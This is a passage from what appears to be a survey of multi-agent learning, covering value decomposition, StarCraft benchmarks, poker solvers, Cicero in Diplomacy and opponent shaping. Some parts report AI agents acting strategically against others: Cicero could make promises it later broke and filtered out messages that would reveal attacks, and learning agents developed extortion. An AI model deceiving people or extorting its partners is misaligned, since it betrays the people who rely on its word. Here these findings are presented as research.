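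Theory also can't predict how well LLM agents will use a communication channel. Being able to send messages never hurts an optimal team, because it can choose not to send any. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) compared talking and silent pairs of LLM-controlled robots that started in different rooms of a simulated house. Talking reduced how often both robots chose the same action on the same object by 41 to 93 percentage points, but the talking pairs completed fewer tasks. The study used Claude 3.5 and Mistral Large, which are now old models, so current ones may do better. Still, it shows that the value of a channel for optimal agents is only an upper limit on what real agents gain from it.

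Message length also affects how quickly agents coordinate. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents in Minecraft that each held private facts about the task. If two equally likely tasks look the same to an agent but require different actions, the agent can succeed at most half the time without a message. A one-bit message would tell them apart, but LLM agents usually write sentences. Small models trained to use a compact code for who does what succeeded as often as with free-form messages and took 68% less time to agree on a plan. Sending the same fields in a wordier structured format took nearly as long as free-form text, so the time saved came mainly from writing less.

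LLMs can also replace the belief calculation. In Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues' *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build a structure together, and each knows only how it should look from their own side. For every goal the person might have, an LLM predicts what they would do, compares this with what they did, and updates the robot's belief. The team finished in fewer steps with this method than with two alternatives, though the pilot had only five participants. The robot's belief depends on the accuracy of the LLM's predictions, which is a particular problem with unfamiliar partners because the robot may not know their conventions.

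### One controller with all the information

No team can do better than the best single controller that receives every agent's observations as they arrive and chooses every agent's action. Such a controller can copy any team by working out what each member would do with its own history. Bernstein and colleagues use the same fact in their proof when they check a joint policy by treating it as the policy of a single agent. In the tiger problem, the controller earns 13.0 and the team without messages earns 5.2.

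The comparison assumes that the controller can reason without limit, gets all the information without delay, and can take all the agents' actions at once. None of this is true of a real LLM agent, so a team could outperform a single agent.

One limit is context size. Suppose a job involves twenty logs of 100,000 tokens each and the model can hold a million tokens. A single agent cannot hold all the logs in context, but twenty agents can read one each. Each agent then has private information, so the agents have to tell each other what they found. A single agent could instead read the logs in turn and keep notes, but each member of a team still has its full log in context and can answer later questions about it.

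Time is the other limit. If each of twenty logs takes six minutes to read, one agent needs two hours, while twenty agents working in parallel need six minutes plus the time to exchange results. The controller in the theorem avoids this delay because it handles all the observations within a single step. A real team's gain depends on how much of the work can run in parallel and how much the agents have to communicate.

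If the whole task fits comfortably in one context and time isn't short, neither limit applies. A team may still beat a single agent built on the same model, but splitting the information among several agents can't be an advantage in itself, since one agent could have seen all of it. More likely, the single agent reasoned less well than it could have, for example by failing to catch its own mistakes, or the team used more computation. Experiments that give both sides the same token budget can separate these two explanations. They can also measure how much teams lose when members fail to share facts that only they know, which the section on controlled experiments covers.

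## Simulation experiments with trained teams that share one reward

A simulator holds the true state and every agent's observations in one program, so the learning algorithm can use all of them, even though each trained agent then acts only on its own history. This approach, called *centralized training with decentralized execution*, became the standard way to train teams of small neural networks that share a reward.

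### Why researchers centralized training

In the simplest approach, each agent learns independently from its own observations and the team's reward. These learners face non-stationarity, and they may also be rewarded for what a teammate out of view did. The opposite approach treats the team as one learner that picks a joint action. This removes the non-stationarity but runs into the curse of many agents, since the learner has to choose among all the joint actions.

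Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) found in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* that a single learner can fail even with two agents. In their experiment, one agent learned something useful and the other stayed idle. They call this the *lazy agent* problem and illustrate it with a soccer team whose reward is the number of goals. The weaker player's shots go in less often, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

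Centralized training is a compromise in which each agent has a network that handles only its own actions, while a central component accounts for how the agents affect one another. Developers discard the central component after training. The Dec-POMDP is still as hard in the worst case, and the method does not solve *credit assignment*, the problem of working out how much each agent's action contributed to the shared result. Researchers have tried three main solutions to this problem.

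### Splitting the team's value into parts

Sunehag and colleagues' value decomposition networks (VDN) assume that the team's value is a sum with one term per agent:

Q_tot(**h**, **a**) = Σ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)

Training applies the Q-learning rule to the sum and backpropagates the error through it into each agent's network. This uses only the team's reward, so nobody has to design individual rewards. No single Qᵢ predicts a reward, so the terms are not true values, and *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that "utility" is the more accurate word.

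The sum is largest when every agent picks the action with its own highest Qᵢ. Ten agents with ten actions each can therefore find the best joint action by comparing 100 numbers instead of 10^10. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains that this shortcut also makes the training targets easy to compute, and that each agent keeps its own network after training.

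A sum is a strong assumption, because it implies that the effect of one agent's action never depends on what the others do. The method in *QMIX* (2018) replaces the sum with a more flexible function of the agents' utilities, which can differ from state to state. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) writes the condition on this function as

Q_tot = f_s(Q₁, …, Qₙ), with ∂f_s/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

Under this *monotonicity* condition, raising one agent's utility can never lower the team's value, so each agent can still choose its own best action. A small "mixing" network computes f_s and satisfies the condition by having no negative weights. A second network takes the full state as input and produces those weights. In a battle, for example, the medic's utility can affect the team's value a lot when soldiers are wounded and very little when they are healthy.

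### Comparing an action with its alternatives

The second solution comes from Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, and its usual name is COMA. It is an *actor-critic* method. Each agent's policy is an actor, and a critic estimates values to guide the actors during training. COMA's critic sees the full state and everyone's actions. For each agent, it compares what the team did with what would have happened on average if only that agent had chosen again:

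Aᵢ(s, **a**) = Q(s, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) Q(s, (a′, **a**₋ᵢ))

The sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′, while the other agents' actions **a**₋ᵢ stay fixed. This sum is the *counterfactual baseline*.

Suppose the team's reward is the sum of one agent's contribution, which is 0 or 1, and its partner's, which is 0 or 10, and each picks at random. If the agent contributes 1 and the partner 0, the team earns 1. This is far below the average of 5.5, so comparing the reward with the average would discourage the agent from repeating a good choice. The counterfactual baseline keeps the partner's contribution at 0 and averages over the agent's own choices. This gives a baseline of 0.5, so the agent's advantage is +0.5.

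Subtracting the baseline doesn't bias learning, because the baseline doesn't depend on which action the agent took. Its average effect on the gradient is b Σ πᵢ ∇ log πᵢ = b ∇ Σ πᵢ, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. An older method, *difference rewards*, compared the team's reward with the reward it would have earned if the agent had taken a default action. That required extra simulations and a sensible default, whereas COMA needs only its critic.

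### A central critic with ordinary policy gradients

The third solution keeps the central critic and drops the special baseline. Each actor follows the ordinary gradient

∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

where V is the critic's estimate of the team's value. Lowe and colleagues' MADDPG (2017) gives every agent its own central critic, so it also works when agents have different rewards. MAPPO combines a central critic with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move a policy. Its independent counterpart, IPPO, gives each agent a critic that sees only what that agent sees.

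Foerster and colleagues had rejected the plain gradient above because it gives every agent the same signal, which becomes very noisy when many teammates are exploring. MAPPO has nevertheless become a standard baseline, so this noise is evidently manageable on common benchmarks.

The third approach is also the easiest to apply to LLMs, because a central critic only has to evaluate the responses the agents gave. In VDN and QMIX, each agent has to compare all its possible actions, and an LLM has far too many possible responses for that.

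### A three-by-three game that value decomposition gets wrong

*QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) tested value decomposition on a game with one state and one decision. Both agents receive the payoff shown.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint action is (A, A). The agents chose actions at random for 20,000 steps, so they tried every combination many times. The next table shows some of the values each method learned.

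| Joint action | True payoff | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 8 | −5.42 | −8.08 | 8.00 |
| A, B | −12 | −4.57 | −8.08 | 6.13 |
| B, C | 0 | −3.63 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| C, B | 0 | −3.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| **Chosen action** | | C, B | B, C | A, A |
| **Payoff** | | 0 | 0 | 8 |

VDN fails because a sum can only rank each agent's actions by their average reward. With a partner that acts at random, A earns (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.3, while B and C each earn −4. The best additive fit therefore ranks A last for both agents.

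QMIX's failure is less clear-cut, because its monotonicity condition made a good fit impossible but the wrong choice came from where training ended up. If both agents' utilities rank A last, monotonicity prevents (A, A) from having a higher value than (A, B). The best fit under that ranking gives all five combinations that contain A their average payoff, (8 − 48)/5 = −8, which is almost exactly what QMIX learned. Son and colleagues blame the monotonicity condition, but a monotonic function could also rank A first, with a value of 8 for (A, A) and −6 everywhere else. That fit leads to the right choice and has a total squared error of 288, compared with 320 for the one QMIX found.

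Better credit assignment would not help either. From a random start, COMA with a perfect critic computes an average advantage of −0.9 for A and +0.4 for each of B and C, so it also moves away from A. As in the stag hunt, the problem is what the partner is likely to do. A is the better choice only if the partner picks it with probability above 0.375, and a random partner does so with probability 0.33.

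QTRAN learns the joint values without restrictions, alongside a sum of utilities. The sum must equal the joint value at the action the agents would choose and be at least as high everywhere else. (When agents can't see the full state, QTRAN adds a correction term to the sum.) Because the sum can exceed the joint value, it can be 6.13 for (A, B), whose true payoff is −12. The error is harmless because 6.13 is still less than 8.

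Son and colleagues also tested the methods on a hunting game, in which the team received a reward of 1 if at least two predators caught the prey together and a penalty if one caught it alone. With four predators and a penalty of 1 or more, VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey. One version of QTRAN kept improving even with a penalty of 1.5, but the basic version never reached a positive score at that penalty. Amato notes that more recent methods often outperform QTRAN, and that QTRAN's proofs don't show that it can represent every problem in which agents could choose separately.

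### StarCraft battles and the return of independent learning

Researchers mostly use short battles from the war game StarCraft, in which each agent controls one soldier or vehicle. To test COMA, Foerster and colleagues made these battles harder by shrinking each unit's field of view and removing built-in commands that combine moving and attacking. COMA did better on average than other multi-agent actor-critic methods, including independent ones. Its best agents were competitive with central controllers that saw the whole battlefield and could use the built-in commands.

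In 2019 Samvelyan and colleagues released the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a standard set of such battles that became the field's main benchmark. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) found that IPPO matched or outperformed the leading centralized methods. Yu, Velu and colleagues reported similarly strong results for MAPPO in 2022. IPPO may succeed partly because PPO's small updates keep teammates from changing too quickly for one another to adapt.

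*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the central critic adds by comparing MAPPO and IPPO, each trained with ten random seeds on 12 maps from SMAX, a simplified version of the StarCraft battles. It also compares networks with memory to networks that react only to the current observation. The table gives the median difference in total reward on some of the maps.

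| Battle | Gain from central critic | Gain from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots per side | 0.009 | 1.241 |
| 8 marines per side | 0.102 | 1.127 |
| 10 marines against 11 | −0.150 | 0.945 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 0.254 | 0.358 |
| 5 units, randomized | 0.372 | 0.459 |
| 20 units, randomized | 0.151 | 0.205 |

The central critic helped on 11 of the 12 maps, but memory helped more on every one. Across all the benchmarks where Tessera and colleagues compared the two critics, the central one had the higher median in 29 of 32 scenarios. Independent learning scored 1.3 points higher in the card game Hanabi. Central critics therefore usually help, though often only a little. These runs provide no evidence about QMIX or COMA.

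High scores on SMAC are also weaker evidence of teamwork than they seem. Ellis and colleagues found that agents could succeed on many of the original maps with a fixed sequence of actions, regardless of what they observed. Their replacement, SMACv2, randomizes the units and starting positions in each episode. *Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading methods struggle with many of SMACv2's scenarios.

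### Do the benchmarks require memory and coordination?

Tessera and colleagues asked the same question across 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks. Besides SMAX and Hanabi, the benchmarks included simple particle worlds (MPE), the cooking game Overcooked, and MaBrax, in which several agents control different joints of one robot.

Their first test asks whether agents benefit from memory. It requires a statistically significant gain in reward over memoryless networks, and evidence that the agents' actions depend on their histories. The other tests use *conditional mutual information*, written I(X; Y | Z), which measures how much X reveals about Y to someone who already knows Z:

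- **Teammate information:** I(hᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ) measures how much agent i's history reveals about agent j's action beyond what j's own history does.
- **Simultaneous coordination:** I(aᵢ; aⱼ | oᵢ, oⱼ) measures how closely two actions at the same step are linked, beyond what the agents' current observations explain.
- **Coordination over time:** This measures how much agent i's past reveals about agent j's next action beyond j's own past, averaged over the episode.

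For these three tests, the researchers shuffled each agent's actions within an episode and counted a property as present if the real data scored above the average for shuffled data.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helps | Teammate information | Simultaneous coordination | Coordination over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, randomized maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
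| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| **Total** | **37** | **16** | **26** | **24** | **30** |

The trained agents' actions depended on history in all 37 scenarios, but memory helped in only 16. Much of what agents remember therefore seems not to affect their reward. MPE was the only environment in which every scenario passed all four tests.

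A task that fails the memory test may still require memory, since the networks may have failed to learn to use it. This plausibly happened in Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own. On one MaBrax robot, networks with memory scored about 1,000 points lower than those without, which suggests that they were harder to train. The five Overcooked V1 scenarios hide nothing from the agents, so we would expect no benefit from memory there. Memory helped in half of the remaining scenarios.

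Passing the information tests is weak evidence too. Pure noise would score above the shuffled average about half the time, and the score used was the highest across agents and training methods. The tests can still detect a change in design. Overcooked V2 was designed to hide information from teammates, and the share of scenarios that passed the teammate-information test rose from 1 in 5 to 9 in 11. The share did not rise on the randomized StarCraft maps, but there were only three.

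Memory helped on all 12 StarCraft maps, but that doesn't show that agents were working out where hidden enemies were. A network can also use memory to count steps and follow a fixed plan.

### Learned messages

One MPE task depends entirely on communication, because the speaker sees the goal but can't move, and the listener can move but doesn't know the goal. The speaker can send messages through a channel of size three. Of the three MPE tasks that Tessera and colleagues tested, this one showed the strongest influence over time, with one agent's past accounting for more than 15% of the uncertainty about the other's actions.

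Agents can learn what to send in the same way that a network learns its internal signals. During training, the message m is a list of numbers that the speaker's network produces and the listener's network reads. If L is the listener's error and θ stands for the speaker's weights, then

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂m) (∂m/∂θ)

The first factor shows how the message should change to reduce the listener's error, and the second shows how to change the speaker's weights to produce that message. Training has to be centralized because the correction passes from one agent's network into the other's. After training, only the messages pass between the agents. Early systems such as CommNet averaged the agents' internal signals and sent everyone the result. Later ones, such as TarMAC, let each receiver weight the messages by relevance.

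Messages between agents may carry little useful information. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, test this by training a separate network to reconstruct the state from an agent's history, with and without its messages. In one StarCraft task, a scout sees the enemy, and its allies must find and attack the enemy together. After two million steps, the messages of several existing methods still didn't let all the allies locate it. The researchers then had an LLM write the messaging rules as code and revise them twice using the reconstruction results. These rules improved both the reconstruction and the team's performance.

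This check shows what a message contains, but an agent can ignore a useful message. A more direct test is to blank out or swap messages during play and measure whether the receivers' actions and the team's reward change.

### Larger teams and longer tasks

Most of these experiments are small. Geng and colleagues, who reviewed about 120 papers published between 2015 and 2024, give the following ranges:

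| Environment | Agents | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| SMAC | 2–27 | 60–400 |
| SMACv2 | 5–20 | 200 |
| Overcooked | 2–3 | 400 |
| Google Research Football | 2–11 | 400–3,000 |
| CityFlow (traffic lights) | 16–2,510 | 180 |

Larger teams usually need some simplification. *Mean-field* methods replace the other agents with their average behavior. A thousand agents with five actions each have about 10^699 joint actions, but a mean-field agent only needs to track the share of its neighbors taking each action. This works best when the agents are similar and no single one matters much, as in traffic, and less well in a small team of specialists. Other methods divide the team into groups or put a manager in charge of the other agents. One such system, FCRL, had difficulty with more than six controllers.

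In long tasks, credit assignment also has to work across time, since a reward at step 400 may depend on a choice at step 10. A common remedy is to divide the task into subgoals. If a manager sets a new subgoal every 20 steps, a 400-step task requires only 20 high-level decisions, and agents can earn a reward for reaching each subgoal. Early systems relied on subgoals written by hand, which rarely worked for other tasks. Newer systems learn subgoals from experience or get them from an LLM. In a system called SAMA, for example, GPT-3.5 divided the task and assigned the parts, and small trained networks carried them out.

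## Simulation experiments with rivals and mixed motives

When agents share a reward, a rising score means the team is getting better. A score against a rival also depends on the rival, so a policy can improve against one opponent while getting worse against others. Researchers often provide opponents through *self-play*, in which an agent trains against copies of itself.

### Why self-play suits two-player zero-sum games

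In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game whatever the opponent does, and the two players don't need to choose the same equilibrium. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria of a game with value v. Playing x guarantees the row player at least v, and playing y′ lets the column player hold the row player to at most v. If they play x and y′, the row player therefore earns exactly v, and neither player can do better by switching. A program can find an equilibrium by playing against itself and then use it against strangers, and it can't lose on average if the players alternate seats.

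*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) notes that this guarantee can be modest. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy only breaks even against any opponent, including one who always plays rock. In poker, it wins money because opponents make costly mistakes.

The guarantee fails in other games, because players may choose strategies from different equilibria that don't work together, as when one programmer chooses "list" and the other "dictionary". Brown and Sandholm's example is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players choose spots on a ring and want to be far from one another. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes an equilibrium separately, they will probably not end up evenly spaced.

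### Counterfactual regret minimization in poker

If both players' average regret goes to zero in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, even if their latest strategies cycle. A complete poker strategy covers every possible hand and sequence of bets, so there are far too many complete strategies to track. In *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) divided the problem into smaller ones by tracking regret separately at each *information set*, a group of game states that a player can't tell apart. In poker, these are the states in which the player holds the same cards and has seen the same bets, whatever the opponent holds.

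For action a at information set I, the *counterfactual regret* after T rounds is

R(I, a) = Σ w(I) [ u(I, a) − u(I) ]

where the sum runs over the rounds. Here u(I, a) is what the player would earn on average by choosing a at I, and u(I) is what its current strategy earns from there. The weight w(I) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to I, assuming that the player itself tries to get there. Leaving out the player's own probabilities means that it keeps learning about situations that its current strategy avoids.

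In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, it chooses at random. In the example below, w(I) is 0.1, and the opponent learns to punish raises after the first round.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Round 1: value of the action | −1 | 1 | 3 |
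| Regret after round 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Round 2: probability | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Round 2: value of the action | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Regret after round 2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Round 3: probability | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets. Reducing the regret at each set separately is therefore enough to bring the average strategy to an equilibrium.

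They tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has almost 10^18 states. Grouping similar hands reduced this to 1.65 × 10^12, and 2 billion rounds took less than 14 days on four processors. Within the simplified game, the best possible opponent could win 0.0022 small bets per hand against the resulting strategy, while a player who always folds loses 0.75. The paper's general bound is too loose to predict this, because for that many rounds it allows an average regret of more than a thousand times the range of payoffs. The researchers also proved a tighter bound for poker. They couldn't compute how much an opponent could win in the full game.

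Later versions of the method produced a series of firsts:

- In 2015, researchers used one called CFR+ to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em, according to the *Survey of Artificial Intelligence for Card Games* (2019).
- In 2017, the program Libratus beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em.
- In 2019, Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. Carnegie Mellon University reports that it won over 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, who played five at a time.

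Pluribus computed its basic strategy by self-play in eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. It then searched for improvements during play. No theorem guarantees that this approach works with six players. It may have worked because poker players have few chances to cooperate and therefore little need for conventions. *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports an 80-fold speed-up of the method on graphics processors.

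### Training against a population

In larger games, agents are usually neural networks that learn by playing against particular opponents. If each new network trains only against the latest one, training can go in circles, with each network beating the one before it but none being better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a network that plays rock leads to one that plays paper, then one that plays scissors, then one that plays rock again.

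*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which keep the old policies as opponents:

1. Start with one random policy for each player.
2. Play the stored policies against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as a one-shot game, in which choosing a policy is the action, and solve it. The solution is a mixture of stored policies.
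4. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from that mixture, add it to the store and return to step 2.

If the first policy plays rock, the best response is paper. Paper always beats rock, so the next opponent plays only paper, and the best response to that is scissors. Once all three policies are stored, the solution plays each a third of the time. No new policy can beat that mixture, so training stops. The drawback is that the payoff table grows quickly with the number of players. If each player has ten policies, there are 100 combinations for two players and a million for six.

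DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league based on a similar idea. Its main agents began by imitating human games, then played one another and frozen earlier versions, with more games against the opponents that beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, which the main agents could then learn to fix. Exploiters didn't have to be good all-round players. In a recent variant of PSRO, *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), an LLM writes the new policies as code.

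### Cicero: planning, language and human partners

Training against a population of rivals can make a policy hard to beat, but the policy doesn't learn the conventions of people outside that population. This matters in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, and no promise is binding.

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report that an algorithm trained purely by self-play was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly with several human players, even when nobody could talk. It had learned a way of playing that worked among copies of itself but did not match what human allies expected. More computing power would not fix this, because the reward in self-play doesn't favor human conventions over others that work equally well. Language adds to the problem, since agents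 trained only with each other can develop codes that people can't read.

Their program, Cicero, therefore planned with a penalty for departing from human play. Let τ be the policy of a model trained to imitate people, given the board and the conversation so far. The planner assumed that each player chooses a policy π to maximize

u(π) − λ KL(π ‖ τ)

where u is the expected payoff and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from τ. Against fixed predictions of the others' moves, the best choice is

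π(a) ∝ τ(a) e^(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the expected payoff of action a. Suppose people in some position attack 20% of the time and hold back 80%, and attacking is worth 1 more. With λ = 10, the formula predicts an attack 22% of the time. With λ = 1 it predicts 40%, and with λ = 0.1 almost 100%.

This also gave Cicero some protection against lies. Another player's promise to retreat makes retreat more likely under τ, but if attacking has a much higher value for that player, Q shifts the prediction back toward an attack. Cicero used a smaller λ for choosing its own moves than for predicting others' moves, so it could depart further from human habits when doing so had a higher expected value.

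The planner then passed an *intent* to the dialogue model, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. An intent consisted of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it was writing to. To teach the model to follow intents, the researchers had to label each message from 40,408 human games with the moves it implied. The moves people made were poor labels because players lie and change their minds, so a separate model inferred the intents after training on conversations that seemed truthful. Experts judged 93% of the resulting messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a model that saw neither the intent nor the board.

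Filters then removed messages that looked like nonsense, contradicted the intent or would reduce Cicero's expected payoff, for instance by revealing an attack to its target. On small test sets, the nonsense filters caught 83% of bad messages, and the check against the intent caught 65%.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The opponents didn't know which games included an AI. The five-minute turns may have helped Cicero by making its occasional odd messages easier to overlook. The ranking measures the whole system, so it doesn't separate the effect of the messages from that of the moves. Cicero also recomputed its plan after every message, so a promise could match its plan when sent and still be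 broken by the end of the turn.

### Why selfish learners tend to defect

Cicero learned its cooperative behavior from people. Agents that learn from their own rewards alone often fail to cooperate, even in the *iterated* prisoner's dilemma, where the same players meet repeatedly and can reward or punish past behavior.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give a simple reason. In their version, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other b, which is more than c. Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection and q₂ + r₂ after cooperation, so that r₂ measures its reciprocity. If player 1 cooperates in a fraction x₁ of rounds, player 2 cooperates in a fraction x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁. Player 1 earns b x₂ − c x₁ per round, which changes with x₁ at the rate

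b r₂ − c

Cooperating more therefore raises a learner's payoff only if the partner's reciprocity exceeds c/b. Random strategies have zero reciprocity on average, so most learners start out by cooperating less.

Learners can, however, come to cooperate when their learning rates differ. In simulations of 2,500 learners with c/b = 1/2, those with the same learning rate ended up always defecting. When the rates varied around the same average, the learners came to return cooperation almost always and to forgive about half of all defections. Every population first became unforgiving, but the slow learners still usually returned cooperation at that point, so others did better by cooperating with them.

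### Shaping the other player's learning

An ordinary learner treats its partner's current policy as fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method, LOLA, that takes the partner's next update into account. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the players' values. If player 2 takes an ordinary gradient step with learning rate η, its parameters change by

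Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂

This step depends on θ₁, because player 1's behavior affects what pays for player 2. LOLA therefore maximizes V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), which is approximately V₁ + Δθ₂ ∂V₁/∂θ₂. Differentiating through Δθ₂ gives player 1 the update direction

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂) (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

(Foerster and colleagues ignore the effect of θ₁ on ∂V₁/∂θ₂.) The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second is player 1's gain from a change in player 2's policy, multiplied by player 1's influence on that change.

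The game above shows why this favors reciprocity. Let b = 2 and c = 1. Suppose player 2 simply cooperates in a fraction x₂ of rounds, while player 1 has parameters q₁ and r₁.

| Player 1's parameter | Ordinary gradient | Added by LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation after a defection, q₁ | −1 | 0 |
| Reciprocity, r₁ | −x₂ | 2η(2 − r₁) |

Unconditional generosity lowers player 1's payoff and doesn't affect what player 2 learns, so q₁ falls. Reciprocity also directly lowers player 1's payoff, but it makes cooperation more profitable for player 2. With x₂ = 0.5 and r₁ = 0, the total slope for r₁ is −0.5 + 4η, which is positive when η is above 0.125. Once r₁ exceeds 0.5, player 2 learns to cooperate more. Player 1's strategy is then close to *tit-for-tat*, which copies the partner's last move.

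Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in an iterated prisoner's dilemma where each player receives −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection.

| Players | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and ordinary | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and ordinary | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

In the Coin Game, two agents move around a grid collecting coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2 points. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of color, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own color.

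LOLA requires a lot of information about its partner, including its parameters, payoffs and learning rule. When the agents had to estimate each other's parameters from behavior, the share of own-color coins fell to about 60%. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) also cites LOLA's noisy second derivatives and its focus on immediate effects as weaknesses. The method is also inconsistent, because when two LOLA agents play each other, each treats the other as an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant", since each agent tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it.

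Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that LOLA agents cooperated when they simulated a few of their partner's updates but earned little when they simulated many. Simulating many updates taught them *extortion*, in which a player makes cooperation the partner's best reply while keeping most of the gains. Extortion works against an ordinary learner, but two extortioners do badly together.

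A later method, Advantage Alignment, avoids differentiating through the partner's update. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), the method adds a term that multiplies how well the agent has done so far by how much its current action helps the others. The agent therefore learns to help the others when it has done well and to hurt them when it has done badly. The method can handle more than two agents. However, it failed a reproduction check in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* by Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), and they left it out of their comparison.

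### Learning to cooperate with varied partners

Meulemans and colleagues trained agents whose memory spanned many games, so the agents could see how a partner changed as it learned. Groups of only these agents ended in mutual defection, but groups that also included ordinary learners came to cooperate. Playing ordinary learners taught the agents that they could induce cooperation, and playing one another made extortion unprofitable. The method also improved rewards in a harder two-player game, in which apples grow only if a player spends time cleaning a river.

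Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, dropped the separate class of ordinary learners. Their agents were small recurrent networks that played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Half of their games were against another learning agent, and half were against fixed opponents with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to work it out during the game and adapt. Under two different training algorithms, the agents came to cooperate with each other.

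Weis and colleagues trace this to the same mechanism. An agent that adapts during a game can be extorted by a partner whose weights are still changing, and two agents that try to extort each other push each other toward cooperation. Two variations of the experiment support this explanation. Agents learned to defect if they never met the fixed opponents, and also if they met them but knew from the start whom they were facing. The second result is stronger evidence because the opponents were the same and only the need to identify them was removed.

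This removes LOLA's main assumptions. The agents have no access to a partner's parameters or payoffs, don't need its learning rule and don't differentiate through its updates. But someone has to choose a suitable set of training opponents, and both learners have to train with it. The evidence comes from one game with two actions. In a separate test that started from two extortioners, agents trained with the more standard of the two algorithms sometimes fell back into defection.

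Lee and colleagues removed the same assumptions by training a network to produce an agent's policy updates. Once trained, the network uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of the agent cooperated in 99.8% of rounds by the end. But against an ordinary learner, the agent got its opponent to cooperate in 93% of rounds while cooperating in only 16% itself. In the Coin Game, the network learned an ordinary update rule and didn't shape its opponent.

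An LLM agent also adapts during a conversation while its weights stay fixed, so a partner that learns across many conversations might be able to extort it in the same way. These experiments used small networks trained for a single game, so they don't show how easily that would happen.

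## Experiments that train language models together

In the past two years, researchers have begun to train several language models jointly, usually by adapting a method designed for a single model.

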